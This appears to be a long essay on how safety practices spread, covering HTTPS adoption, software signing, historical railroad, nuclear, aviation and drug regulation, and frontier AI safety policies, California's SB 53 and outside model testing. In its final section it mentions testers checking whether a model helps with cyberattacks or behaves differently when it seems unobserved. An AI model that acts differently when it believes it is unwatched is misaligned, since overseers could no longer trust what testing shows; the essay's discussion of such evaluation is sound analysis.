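Breaches, rules and lawsuits make neglect more expensive. A practice may also spread without them, because it gets cheaper, because a supplier turns it on by default, or because customers refuse to buy without it. Many security specialists doubt that this happens often. Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues (2024) write in *Building Trust* that security usually lags years behind a technology until a major incident forces the industry to correct itself. The spread of web encryption is probably the best evidence against this view.

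### How the web became encrypted

HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website so that others on the same network cannot read or alter it. The site needs a certificate, a digital document from a recognised certificate authority confirming that the site controls its address. Netscape introduced HTTPS in 1994, but 20 years later most page loads still did not use it. A certificate could cost hundreds of dollars a year, according to the Internet Health Report. According to slides from Let's Encrypt's *Ten Years as a Free, Open, and Automated Certificate Authority* (2025), other obstacles were that getting a certificate was mostly a complex manual job and that people weren't convinced they needed one.

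Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority that opened to the public in December 2015, issues website certificates for free, with no forms to fill in. A program on the website's server requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt sends back a small task that only the site's operator can do, such as placing a particular file at the site's address. It issues the certificate once it confirms that the task is done. The program later renews the certificate automatically.

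| Date | Firefox page loads using HTTPS | Events around that time |
|---|---|---|
| About 2014 | Under 30% | Google starts to favour HTTPS sites in search results (August 2014) |
| December 2015 | 40% | Let's Encrypt opens |
| October 2016 | Over 50% on one day | |
| January 2017 | 50%, two-week average | Chrome warns about unencrypted pages that ask for passwords or card numbers |
| June 2017 | 58% | |
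| December 2017 | 66% | |
| Early 2020 | 81% | Chrome has labelled all unencrypted pages "Not secure" since July 2018 |
| Since then | About 80% | |

The first and last figures come from ISRG, the organisation that runs Let's Encrypt. The figures for 2015 and 2016 are from Slashdot's *Firefox Users Reach HTTPS Encryption Milestone*, and the January 2017 figure is from Threatpost. The figures for June 2017 and 2020 are from Changelog's *Let's Encrypt has issued 1 billion certificates*, and the figure for the end of 2017 is from Slashdot's *EFF Applauds 'Massive Change' to HTTPS*.

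Chrome's figures for HTTPS use are higher, at 30 to 45% in 2015 and 95 to 99% around 2020 (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025, *HTTPS by default*). The two browsers have different users and may count page loads differently, but HTTPS use levels off at about the same time in both.

### Which cause did the work

The odds of an encrypted page load in Firefox rose by half in 2016, nearly doubled in 2017, and then rose by about half each year until early 2020. Growth was fastest in 2017, which began with Chrome's first warnings. But Let's Encrypt's total also rose that year, from about 28 million certificates to 177 million, so the timing doesn't separate the effect of the warnings from that of the certificates. Growth didn't obviously accelerate after the broader warning of July 2018, though an average over two years could hide a brief acceleration.

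Encryption was spreading before Let's Encrypt opened, so its free certificates cannot explain the first part of the rise. The June 2013 disclosures by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, are a better candidate. They showed mass collection of internet traffic, which made encryption seem much more necessary. Large companies could already afford certificates, and some of them, including Yahoo, encrypted more of their services over the following months. A few such decisions can greatly increase the share of page visits that are encrypted. Thompson, Savage and colleagues (2018) point out that most visits were encrypted only because a minority of popular sites supported HTTPS.

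Work on Let's Encrypt began before the disclosures, however, so they did not prompt it. Its founders, including Eric Rescorla, who had measured patching in 2002, started in 2012 and incorporated ISRG in May 2013, a month before the first newspaper story. Owners of small sites who read the news and wanted to encrypt still faced the same price and tedious procedure.

Google's change to its search rankings probably mattered least. Google said at the time that it was a very light signal affecting fewer than 1% of searches, though some site owners may have feared that its effect would grow.

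Free certificates had their largest effect through hosting companies. In *EFF*, Price (2016) quotes the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, which attributed a sizeable part of the growth to very large hosts, such as WordPress.com, Shopify and OVH, that made HTTPS the default for their customers' sites without the customers having to do anything. At even $10 per certificate, a host with a million customer addresses would have spent $10 million a year, so few hosts would have done this at the old prices.

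In June 2017, Let's Encrypt served about 46 million websites with 11 full-time staff and a budget of $2.61 million, or almost 6 cents per site. By early 2020 it served 192 million with 13 staff and about $3.35 million, under 2 cents per site. Its certificates are now on about 60% of all websites, according to W3Techs' *Usage statistics and market share of Let's Encrypt as SSL certificate authority*. Some of those sites would have bought a certificate elsewhere, and Let's Encrypt's director, Aas (2025), writes in *A Note from our Executive Director* that it "can't claim all the credit".

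Browser warnings about unencrypted pages depended on many sites having already adopted encryption. In 2014, a browser would have had to warn about 70% of pages, which would have taught people to ignore the warning. Thompson and colleagues, who work on Chrome's security, say that today's high level of encryption makes stronger measures possible. After a trial in which the median user saw less than one warning a week, they planned for Chrome to ask users' permission before opening any unencrypted public site, starting in October 2026.

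They also contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted page loads. For many of these companies, switching to encryption was not especially hard but "simply has not received attention", even though certificates were free. Free certificates also don't explain why the encrypted share of Firefox page loads reached about 95% in the United States but stopped at 80% worldwide, since certificates cost the same everywhere.

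The disclosures probably encouraged large companies to adopt HTTPS, so an incident played some part in its spread. Small sites followed in large numbers only when others did the work of setting it up for them. HTTPS took about 22 years from first use to reach half of page loads, and its share rose from 40% to 81% in little more than four years.

### Software signing after SolarWinds

The 2020 SolarWinds attack renewed interest in software signing. A developer attaches a cryptographic signature to a file, and anyone who installs the file can check who released it and whether it has been altered since. Ordinary signing would not have stopped the attack, because SolarWinds unknowingly signed the infected update. Newer signed records, called attestations, also identify the source code and automated process that produced a file, so outsiders can check those too.

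With older signing tools, a developer had to guard a secret key for years and help users find the matching public key. Sigstore, publicly released in 2021, within a year of the incident, lets developers sign through an account they already have, such as a GitHub login. It recorded 46 million signatures in its first 13 months, according to *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (Kalu, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

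*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) looked for changes in package signing within six months of major events between 2015 and 2023. It covered four registries, the public libraries from which programmers download components: PyPI for Python, Maven Central for Java, Docker Hub for packaged applications and Hugging Face for AI models. The SolarWinds attack had no discernible effect on signing, and neither did the American executive order that followed it. Even a 2019 break-in at Docker Hub did not lead its users to sign more.

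The registries' policies affected how often files were signed. Maven Central has required signatures since 2005, and 97.1% of the files published there in 2023 had one. The other three registries were all below 2%. In 2018, PyPI removed the parts of its website that encouraged signing, and signing fell.

These counts cover only each registry's established form of signature, so they would miss most use of Sigstore. They show that a famous attack did not lead volunteers to adopt a difficult tool, but they are little evidence of how volunteers would respond to an easy one. A six-month window would also miss slower effects. For example, SolarWinds may well have helped Sigstore attract money and engineers.

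PyPI later came closer to testing whether an easy tool increases adoption. In October 2024 it made attestations, built on Sigstore, the default for projects that used its recommended automated publishing method on GitHub. About 20,000 packages could then produce them "with no changes needed", according to *Attestations* (2024) by Trail of Bits, whose engineers helped to build the feature. Only 0.2% of the PyPI files in Schorlemmer and colleagues' sample had a signature in 2023. PyPI (2025) reported that 17% of all uploads carried an attestation in 2025. The two figures count different kinds of signature, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The SolarWinds attack is also unlikely to explain it, since it had happened about four years before the default changed.

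A default affects a package only when someone releases a new version. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) found that just 2.0 to 6.6% of all packages had attestations in 2026 across four registries, including PyPI and npm, the main JavaScript registry. Santos-Grueiro's *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) found attestations on 43% of regularly released packages at npm and 40% at PyPI. Many of the packages without attestations are probably abandoned projects.

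In *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security* (Kalu, Singla and colleagues, 2024), 18 practitioners described security failures they had experienced, but only one said a failure had changed how the organisation signed software. The 2025 study of Sigstore found that frustration with older tools was a bigger reason for companies to switch than regulation, although four participants cited standards or rules. One of them said a standard "sped up the process" once people had to be convinced. The two studies appear to draw on nearly the same interviews, so they should count as one piece of evidence. Several participants also had personal ties to Sigstore.

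The easy tool, and above all the default, did most of the work that anybody has measured. The attack's contribution was at best indirect.

### Customers' questions and new colleagues

Large customers can require suppliers to adopt a practice as a condition of doing business. Before a bank buys software, it often sends the supplier a questionnaire with dozens or hundreds of questions, such as whether staff use multifactor authentication and how quickly the supplier installs patches. In 2005 a group of large American banks and accounting firms began to develop a shared questionnaire, so that suppliers would not have to answer a different one for every bank.

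A customer's security questionnaire gives a supplier a clear financial reason to adopt a practice. If a $300,000 contract depends on a control that costs $40,000, the sales manager will argue for the control, even though nobody can show that it will prevent a breach. Later customers then benefit from it too. But buyers can ask only about practices they know of, contracts may come up for renewal only every few years, and few buyers check the answers. A supplier that answers "yes" to threat modelling may have done it only once. Completed questionnaires are private, so nobody has good figures on how much they change suppliers' behaviour.

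Customers showed little interest in signing. One practitioner in the 2024 interviews had tried to interest customers in the company's signatures but knew of none who verified them. Companies that control access to a market had more influence. Another practitioner's company signed its programs largely because operating systems would otherwise block them. Similarly, developers normally cannot publish on Maven Central without signing.

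People also take practices with them when they change jobs. At one company in the Sigstore study, many of the first 10 to 20 employees had been involved in the Sigstore community before they joined. Former penetration testers introduced threat modelling at some of the Dutch organisations. Practices spread slowly this way at first, when few specialists know them. If a firm hires one security specialist every two years and a tenth of specialists know a method, the firm will wait 20 years on average to hire one who does. If half know it, the average wait is four years. Small firms that rarely hire specialists may wait far longer.

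### What can become a default

A practice can become a default when the same setting suits nearly everybody, a machine can apply it, and a central party, such as a hosting company or a registry, can switch it on. HTTPS meets all of these conditions for public websites but not for private addresses inside company networks, which receive much of the remaining unencrypted traffic. Many networks use the same private addresses, so a certificate authority has no single owner to check. Patching meets the conditions only partly, because many companies need to test updates first.

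Threat modelling does not meet the first condition. A shoe shop and an addiction clinic need different answers for the same password-reset page, so someone who understands the business has to decide, and decide again when the design changes. BSIMM's 2018 participants had nearly 136,000 applications. If each took a specialist two days, modelling them all once would take more than 1,200 person-years. By comparison, Let's Encrypt served 192 million websites with 13 people.

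Whether a practice can become a default or needs judgment each time probably matters more for predicting adoption than how useful the practice is. A default replaces thousands of separate decisions with a few, so adoption can jump within a few years once somebody has built the default and the large platforms accept it. A practice that needs judgment each time spreads only as fast as firms can hire or train people to do it. Such a practice can later become a default, as issuing certificates did after once requiring human effort, but only when software can do the whole task reliably.

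The usual objection is that cheap tools can spread without spreading competence. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* provides some of the best evidence for this. The researchers tried to rebuild published packages from their source code to see whether an outsider could confirm that package and source matched. They succeeded far more often with packages that had attestations or similar publishing records. But rebuilding those same packages without using the records lowered the success rate by at most 3.6 percentage points, and the packages with records still beat the general sample by 16.5 to 39.9 points. Most of the advantage came from how these projects already built and released their software, so a careless project should expect little gain from switching on attestations.

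Signatures also only protect users if someone checks them. When PyPI introduced its default, the standard installation tools did not verify attestations, which Trail of Bits called unacceptable in the long run. The practitioners in the 2024 interviews all worked for organisations that signed their final products, but they rarely verified the signatures on the components they used. Some described signing as a box to tick.

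A well-designed tool can make up for a lack of skill in the step it automates. In 2023 about a quarter of the signatures on Maven Central were invalid, mostly because of expired, missing or faulty keys, although developers there had been signing for 18 years. Docker Hub's built-in tool checks each signature as it creates it, and Schorlemmer and colleagues found no invalid signatures there. But only 1% of Docker Hub's files were signed, because using the tool was optional. Developers still have to choose to use such a tool unless it is the default, and they still need the skill to do the steps it doesn't automate.

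## How long comparable practices took in older industries

Threat modelling took 24 years to go from an internal memo to something close to a legal requirement. The table dates one practice in each of five older industries, which gives some idea of whether 24 years is unusual. The dates are for the United States unless otherwise noted.

| Practice | First use | First company-wide mandate | First legal or contractual requirement | Use by most | Adequate performance by most |
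|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air brakes on trains | 1869 | Some western freight lines, by about 1883 | 1893 law, fully in force in 1900 | Passenger trains about 1877, freight trains about 1900 | About 1910 |
| Testing drugs before sale | By 1910 | Not clearly dated | 1938 for safety, 1962 for effectiveness | Soon after 1938, for new drugs | After 1962 |
| Certifying aircraft designs | 1919, in Britain | Does not apply, because governments certify | 1919 in Britain, 1926 in the US | Late 1920s | No firm date |
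| Peer inspection of nuclear plants | 1980 | 1980, as utilities joined | 1980s, through insurers | Early 1980s | About 1990 |
| Hazard studies in chemical plants | 1963, in Britain | Not clearly dated | 1982 in Europe, 1992 nationally in the US | By 1997, in plants under the US rule | Not shown |

The last column is the least certain, because it depends on what counts as adequate. For air brakes, I used 1910, when regulators required working brakes on 85% of the cars in a train. For nuclear plants, I used the fall in emergency shutdowns.

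Air brakes took 24 years from first use to a national law, chemical hazard studies took 29, and drug testing took at least 28. Threat modelling's 24 years is therefore ordinary, although three cases are too few to show how long adoption normally takes.

### One brake, two speeds

Before George Westinghouse patented his air brake in 1869, brakemen stopped a train by walking along the roofs of moving cars and turning a wheel on each one. Air brakes let the engineer stop all the cars from the locomotive. Usselman (1984), in *Air Brakes for Freight Trains*, found that almost all passenger trains had switched to air brakes by about 1877. In 1889, fewer than 8% of freight cars had automatic air brakes.

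The same companies ran passenger and freight trains, so they knew about the air brake. But freight cars travelled over many companies' lines, and a car's air brake was useless if the cars ahead of it had no air pipe. A railroad that equipped its own cars got little benefit until others did the same. Western railroads, which had steep grades and common owners who could act together, adopted air brakes on freight cars first. By 1891, 75 to 80% of the Northern Pacific's freight cars had them, according to notes published by Stanford University.

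The early brake also worked badly on long trains. In trials in 1886 and 1887, the front cars braked well before the rear ones, which then slammed into them. Westinghouse fixed this in late 1887 with a faster valve. Much of the delay on freight trains was therefore a wait for a brake that worked on them, just as southern farmers had to wait for hybrid corn that suited their land.

Cost mattered too. Railroads had laid steel rails on about 80% of their track by 1890, less than 30 years after first using them, without any law requiring them to. Steel rails saved far more money than air brakes did. Usselman accepts that this comparison may be right in hindsight, but letters from railroad managers show that they did not know at the time how much the brakes would save.

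Employers knew that injuries cost them little. Aldrich writes in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* that surveys from around 1900 found that only about half of the families of fatally injured workers recovered anything, and the average payment was about half a year's wages. He credits the new federal railroad regulator's first accident statistics, published in 1889 and 1890, with helping to persuade Congress to act.

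In 1893, the U.S. Congress passed *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*, which required air brakes and automatic couplers by January 1898. Because railroads shared cars, the law let a railroad that complied refuse other companies' cars if they lacked compatible brakes. It also raised the cost of injuries, because a company could no longer argue that a worker hurt by illegal equipment had accepted the risk. The regulator postponed the deadline to 1900 because a depression had left railroads short of money, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Milestones in Railroad Safety*.

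According to Aldrich, deaths among trainmen from braking work fell from 3.25 per thousand in 1889 to 2.03 in 1901, and those from coupling cars fell from 1.73 to 0.78. Some of this decline might have happened without the American law, since the death rate from all causes among British trainmen, who were not covered by it, nearly halved over the same years.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

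On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. In 1977, a valve had stuck open at a similar plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made much the same mistake. That reactor was running at low power, so little harm followed. Nobody made sure that the operators in Pennsylvania learned of the incident.

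By December 1979 the utilities had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants and share safety lessons. They acted quickly because the accident at Three Mile Island that March had hurt all of them, as the title of political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 book on the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, suggests. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission made the owners of other reactors from the same manufacturer shut them down to make changes, and it issued no new operating licences for most of a year. Under federal law, each utility could also owe up to $5 million per reactor for an accident at any plant if the damage exceeded the ordinary insurance.

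A firm in this position would want to inspect its rivals because their accidents can cost it more than its own. Suppose that 50 utilities each have a 1% chance per year of an accident that would cost the utility responsible $2 billion and every other utility $500 million. Each utility's expected annual loss is $20 million from its own accidents and $245 million from accidents at the other 49. Inspections that cut every utility's risk by a tenth would save each one an expected $26.5 million a year, $24.5 million of it from the lower risk at the others.

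Each utility would still prefer the others to do the work, so INPO needed a way to press careless members to improve. Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, spend about two weeks at a plant and then grade it. INPO keeps the grades from the public but reveals them at a meeting of the chief executives, who dislike ranking last among their peers. One nuclear official told Claims Journal (2010) that "we sink or swim together", and that a chief executive returns a call from INPO's head immediately.

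Embarrassment was not always enough to make a plant improve. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its criticism carried little weight until the federal regulator showed that it would close a plant. In March 1987 the regulator shut Peach Bottom after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner a scathing letter about its management, and the owner's two most senior executives left within months.

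The utilities' jointly owned insurer also supported INPO by making membership a condition of cover and basing its premiums partly on INPO's grades. No law requires a utility to belong, but one that left would have trouble insuring its plant.

Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. The regulator tightened its rules over the same years, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from INPO. Conditions were also unusually favourable because there were only a few dozen utilities, and most had a local monopoly, so they lost no customers by teaching one another.

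A shared reputation does not produce this result by itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the Chinese milk scandal of 2008, in which one producer's contaminated baby formula put thousands of babies in hospital and damaged trust in the country's milk for at least a decade. Every Chinese dairy had a reason to prevent that, but none could easily inspect all the others. In 1988 the American chemical industry started Responsible Care, a voluntary programme that at first had no outside inspections or serious penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members were reducing their pollution no faster than other chemical companies, and possibly more slowly.

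### Why aviation asked for rules

American aircraft manufacturers and airlines wanted federal regulation before it existed. Herbert Hoover, then commerce secretary, remarked that no other industry was asking the government to regulate it.

The reason was commercial. After the First World War the army sold off thousands of cheap training planes. Travelling stunt pilots flew them from farm fields and often maintained them badly, and newspapers covered the crashes. Passengers could not tell a safe aircraft from a dangerous one, so the crashes hurt careful companies too. Anderson described the same problem in software. Insurers charged high premiums or refused cover, and investors stayed away. In 1925 Congress opened airmail to private contractors, which gave companies a reason to buy better aircraft if they could raise the money.

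With a federal certificate, passengers, insurers and bankers would know which aircraft had passed an inspection. Federal certification would also replace a growing number of differing state rules, which made little sense for aircraft that could cross several states in a day. Manufacturers also had a commercial motive, since strict rules would ground many of the surplus planes that competed with their new ones.

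Congress had considered aviation bills since shortly after the First World War, but lawmakers disagreed about how far federal power extended and whether to combine civil and military aviation. In September 1925 a navy airship broke up in a storm over Ohio, killing 14 people, and a prominent army officer accused his superiors of negligence. President Coolidge appointed a board to study aviation policy. The board recommended federal support and regulation for civil flying, and the Air Commerce Act became law in May 1926. The government certified its first aircraft design in March 1927.

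The airline industry has stayed interested in safety because its customers are the people a crash would kill. Fiebig contrasts this with computer security, where the victims of a breach are often not the firm's customers. He adds that a regulator can bar an unsafe airline from landing much more easily than it can block a foreign website.

Even so, certification can weaken after decades of success. The Federal Aviation Administration gradually let Boeing employees do more of its certification work. In surveys cited by Brundage and colleagues, 39% of these employees reported undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and a 2020 law restricted this delegation.

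### Two lags that are easy to confuse

Air brakes took about 31 years to go from invention to common use on freight trains, and chemical hazard studies took about 34. The time from a disaster to a rule can be much shorter. Comparisons between industries that took decades to adopt a practice and others that took months often mix these two measures.

| Disaster | What followed | Time between | What already existed |
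|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous sulfanilamide medicine, autumn 1937 | Drug makers must submit evidence of safety, June 1938 | About 8 months | A drug bill from 1933, without this requirement |
| Grand Canyon air collision, June 1956 | Federal Aviation Act, August 1958 | 26 months | Plans to modernise air traffic control |
| Thalidomide withdrawn in West Germany, November 1961 | Drug makers must also show effectiveness, October 1962 | 11 months | A 1961 bill with this requirement |
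| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | INPO, December 1979 | About 8 months | The US Navy's inspections of its own reactors |
| Bhopal gas leak, December 1984 | US rule on chemical hazard studies, February 1992 | Over 7 years | The method, used since 1963 |

Fast responses usually relied on work that somebody had already spent years doing. INPO could start inspecting in 1980 partly because the navy had inspected its reactors for years, and INPO's first president had commanded the navy's first nuclear submarine.

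The history of chemical hazard studies shows both lags in one industry. In 1963 engineers at the British company ICI began to review plant designs by asking, for each pipe or vessel in turn, what would happen if there were no flow, more flow, reverse flow and so on. The method resembles threat modelling with STRIDE, and it also needs people who know the plant. A gas leak from a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The United States did not issue a rule requiring hazard studies until 1992, after explosions at two Texas plants had killed 40 people and Congress had ordered the government to write one. That was seven years after Bhopal but only 28 months after the first Texas explosion, in October 1989.

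The rule then gave companies until 1997 to finish their first studies. Few inspectors checked the quality of the work. Between 1995 and early 2005, federal officials carried out only nine planned full inspections in the industries the rule targeted, none of them at an oil refinery. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers.

### Whether disasters caused the rules

If a safety rule had already been proposed before a disaster, the disaster may only have sped up its adoption, though people often credit disasters with the rules that followed. IADC's *A New Culture of Safety*, for example, says that aviation, chemicals and nuclear power came to treat safety as a collective responsibility in response to disasters.

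The 1962 drug law is the clearest case of a disaster helping an existing proposal pass. Senator Estes Kefauver had investigated the drug industry since 1959, and his 1961 bill would have made companies prove that their drugs worked. The bill was losing support until July 1962, when a newspaper reported that an American official, Frances Kelsey, had kept thalidomide off the market. The drug had caused severe birth defects abroad. Less than three months later, a stronger bill became law. Yet thalidomide did work as a sedative. It was unsafe, and Kelsey had blocked it using the powers of the 1938 law.

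A disaster changed the content of the 1938 drug law as well as its timing. Congress had debated a stronger drug law since 1933, but the bills did not require companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it. In 1937 the Massengill company sold sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in a poisonous liquid that it had not tested, and more than 100 people died. Legislators then added the safety requirement.

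The Grand Canyon collision, which killed 128 people, falls in between. Two sound airliners met in airspace where nobody was keeping them apart, so the accident had little to do with aircraft certification. Four months before the collision, the president had appointed an adviser to plan better air traffic control. A single agency with power over all airspace came only after more collisions. Senator Mike Monroney introduced the bill to create it on 21 May 1958, the day after a military jet hit an airliner over Maryland.

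Railroad history shows that a disaster is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety regulation. *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993) lists wrecks between 1853 and 1876 that each killed dozens of people. A senator called for a federal investigation in 1871, but Congress did not act until 22 years later, in 1893, and then mainly to protect freight workers, who died one or two at a time. By then, years of campaigning, conflicting state laws and new statistics had persuaded even parts of the industry that it needed a national standard.

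*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that organisations usually knew about the hazards behind major disasters but failed to act on them. The near-accident in Ohio fits this view. But investigators look for warnings after a disaster, and almost any large organisation has also recorded warnings about accidents that never happened.

Disasters seem to have affected when rules arrived more than what they required. The three conditions under which breaches changed practice at software companies and retailers also help explain the differences. After Three Mile Island, the cause was fairly clear, a remedy was available, and the people who could adopt it were bearing the losses. After Bhopal, American chemical companies could see the harm, but it had fallen mostly on people in India.

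### The cases nobody studies

All five industries in the table eventually reformed, which is partly why historians have written about them. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw eight lessons from aviation and nuclear power in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*. They chose these two industries because joint industry bodies had been key to improving their safety. That is a sensible way to learn how such bodies work, but it cannot show how often they succeed. Brundage and colleagues cover more fields, from food testing to financial auditing, and include failures such as Enron, but they too selected fields with established systems of outside checks. Even their aviation example covers only scheduled commercial flights in developed countries, because other kinds of flying tend to be much less safe.

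Disasters that don't lead to reform get less attention. In 1989 contaminated batches of L-tryptophan, a dietary supplement, made more than 1,500 Americans ill and killed at least 37. The government took the product off the market, but Congress did not require supplement makers to prove their products safe before sale, a rule it had imposed on drug makers in 1938. In 1994, after heavy lobbying by the supplement industry, Congress passed a law that limited the government's power over supplements.

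Reforms that aren't tied to a single famous disaster are also easy to miss. Between 1911 and 1921, 44 US states passed laws that made employers pay for workplace injuries at fixed rates, whoever was at fault. Employers supported these laws partly because they made costs predictable. Aldrich credits the laws and stricter liability for railroads with starting the long decline in American work accidents.

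These omissions make the usual lag from disaster to rule look too short. If five industries adopt a rule within a year of their own disasters and five others never adopt one after theirs, a historian who studies only the first five will report a lag of less than a year.

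## How quickly AI safety practices have spread so far

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have adopted some safety practices within two or three years of their first use. There are few such companies and they announce most of their promises, so the early milestones are easier to date than those of threat modelling. Outsiders see little of the safety work itself, so it is harder to tell whether the companies do it well.

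| Milestone | Frontier safety policy | Testing by outsiders before release | External audit of safety controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use | September 2023 | By March 2023 | Not clearly dated |
| First company-wide mandate | September 2023, since the first policy bound the whole company | Not clearly dated | Not clearly dated |
| First legal or contractual requirement | August 2025 in the EU, January 2026 in California | Only in part, through an EU code that companies may sign | Not through the White House accord, which is voluntary |
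| Use by most firms in a stated population | Early 2025, at 12 of the 20 companies that promised one | Not shown | Due by 31 December 2026 at the accord's six signatories |
| Adequate performance by most | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

### Frontier safety policies

A frontier safety policy is a developer's published plan for testing its models for severe risks and responding to any it finds. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first policy that September.

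Most of these policies work the same way. The developer describes an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone with a basic science education make a biological weapon, and tests new models for it. If a model comes close, the developer has to guard it better against theft and misuse. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer has to delay the release or, under some policies, stop developing the model.

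At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a frontier AI safety policy, and four more joined them later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. Most of the twelve policies appeared in early 2025, around the Paris summit that the companies had accepted as their deadline. The practice therefore took about 17 months to spread from its first use to most of the twenty companies.

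METR counted twelve frontier AI safety policies in March 2025, and the total did not change for the rest of the year. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published no such policy, including the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu. The remaining two signatories, IBM and Samsung, had published documents on AI governance or safety that METR did not count.

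The most recent count, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers a different group of companies. It found policies at five of nine leading developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had none more than a year after the deadline. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which had not joined the Seoul promise, also had none. A narrow majority of each group had therefore adopted policies, 60% of the companies that made the promise and 56% of the nine leading developers.

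The policies also differ in content. METR found that all twelve described safeguards for released models and some form of oversight, but only nine defined dangerous levels of ability and only eight set conditions for halting development. Seven companies said they would try to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. Without that effort, a developer may wrongly conclude that a model is harmless because the tests missed some of its abilities.

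### Weaker promises

A company can still count as an adopter of a safety policy after weakening or removing its most demanding commitment. The Future of Life Institute found that four adopters, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. Anthropic had replaced a commitment to pause with a commitment to consider pausing, depending on what competitors were doing. OpenAI had allowed itself to adjust its requirements if competitors released risky models without similar safeguards.

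The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and its grades are the opinions of seven reviewers working mostly from public documents. The finding about pauses doesn't depend on their judgment, though, because anyone can compare a policy's old wording with the new. The reviewers also gave credit for improvements, such as Google DeepMind extending its policy to cover manipulation and the risks of using a model inside the company before release. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023 to version 3.4, and revising a policy for a new technology is sensible in itself. Even after the change, the reviewers gave Anthropic the highest grade for its policy, a B−.

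If one developer pauses and the others carry on, the world may get equally dangerous models from less careful companies. This is a serious argument for making a pause depend on what competitors do, but doing so lets the least careful competitor set the standard for everyone.

GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* identifies six companies whose policies allow them to consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. This approach can hide growth in total risk. Suppose developers take turns releasing models, and each release adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack. Every developer can truthfully report that its model adds only 0.2 points, but after ten releases the chance has risen by two points. Measuring against a fixed baseline, such as a world with only the models of 2023, would avoid this problem.

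Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that has begun to erode before governments have a lasting replacement. That description fits the pledges to pause, which were the most burdensome part of the system, but companies have mostly continued publishing, testing and reporting.

### What the law requires

In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the state's first attempt to regulate frontier models. The governor then convened a group of experts, which reported in June 2025, and the legislature based a new bill, SB 53, on its recommendations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor". The governor signed it on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California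 Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law took effect 27 months after the first frontier safety policy.

The law's main duties fall on companies that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a framework that covers its risk thresholds, safeguards, internal governance, security, incident response and use of outside evaluators (law firm McGuireWoods, 2025). It must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain why.

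SB 53 also requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. But the company still chooses the thresholds, and it may weaken its commitments if it does so openly. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, since their commitments become binding. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, weeks after the law took effect. The timing alone doesn't show that the law was the cause, and competition is at least as likely an explanation.

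In the European Union, duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, five months before California's. Developers of the models with the greatest potential for harm must assess and reduce severe risks. A code of practice, completed in July 2025, gives them one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter must write a framework with measurable levels of risk, including at least one level that the model has not yet reached. The European Commission could not fine developers under these rules before August 2026.

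The law seems to have led companies to write more down. The Future of Life Institute reports that the five companies with safety policies published fuller ones as the American and European deadlines approached. But its reviewers found that few of the policies' thresholds were numerical, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell when a company has crossed one.

Nobody has yet shown whether SB 53 makes companies behave more safely. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, offers guidance on carrying out the law but does not measure compliance. It lists basic choices that California still faces, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It also recommends that the state strengthen the organisations that could check companies' claims. The law relies on companies to disclose their evidence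 and on the government to verify it, and for now disclosure is further along than verification. New York and Illinois have nevertheless adopted similar frameworks.

### Testing by outsiders

In early 2023 OpenAI let the group that later became METR test GPT-4 before its release. METR has since worked on trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Government institutes in Britain and the United States, academics and private companies also test models. An outside tester may try to get a model to help with a cyberattack, or check whether it behaves differently when it appears to be unobserved.

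Of the nine developers in the July index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had established testing partnerships, and Meta had increased its use of outside evaluators. The reviewers found little to assess at most of the others. Outside testing is therefore normal among the leading developers, but probably not among most of the nine.

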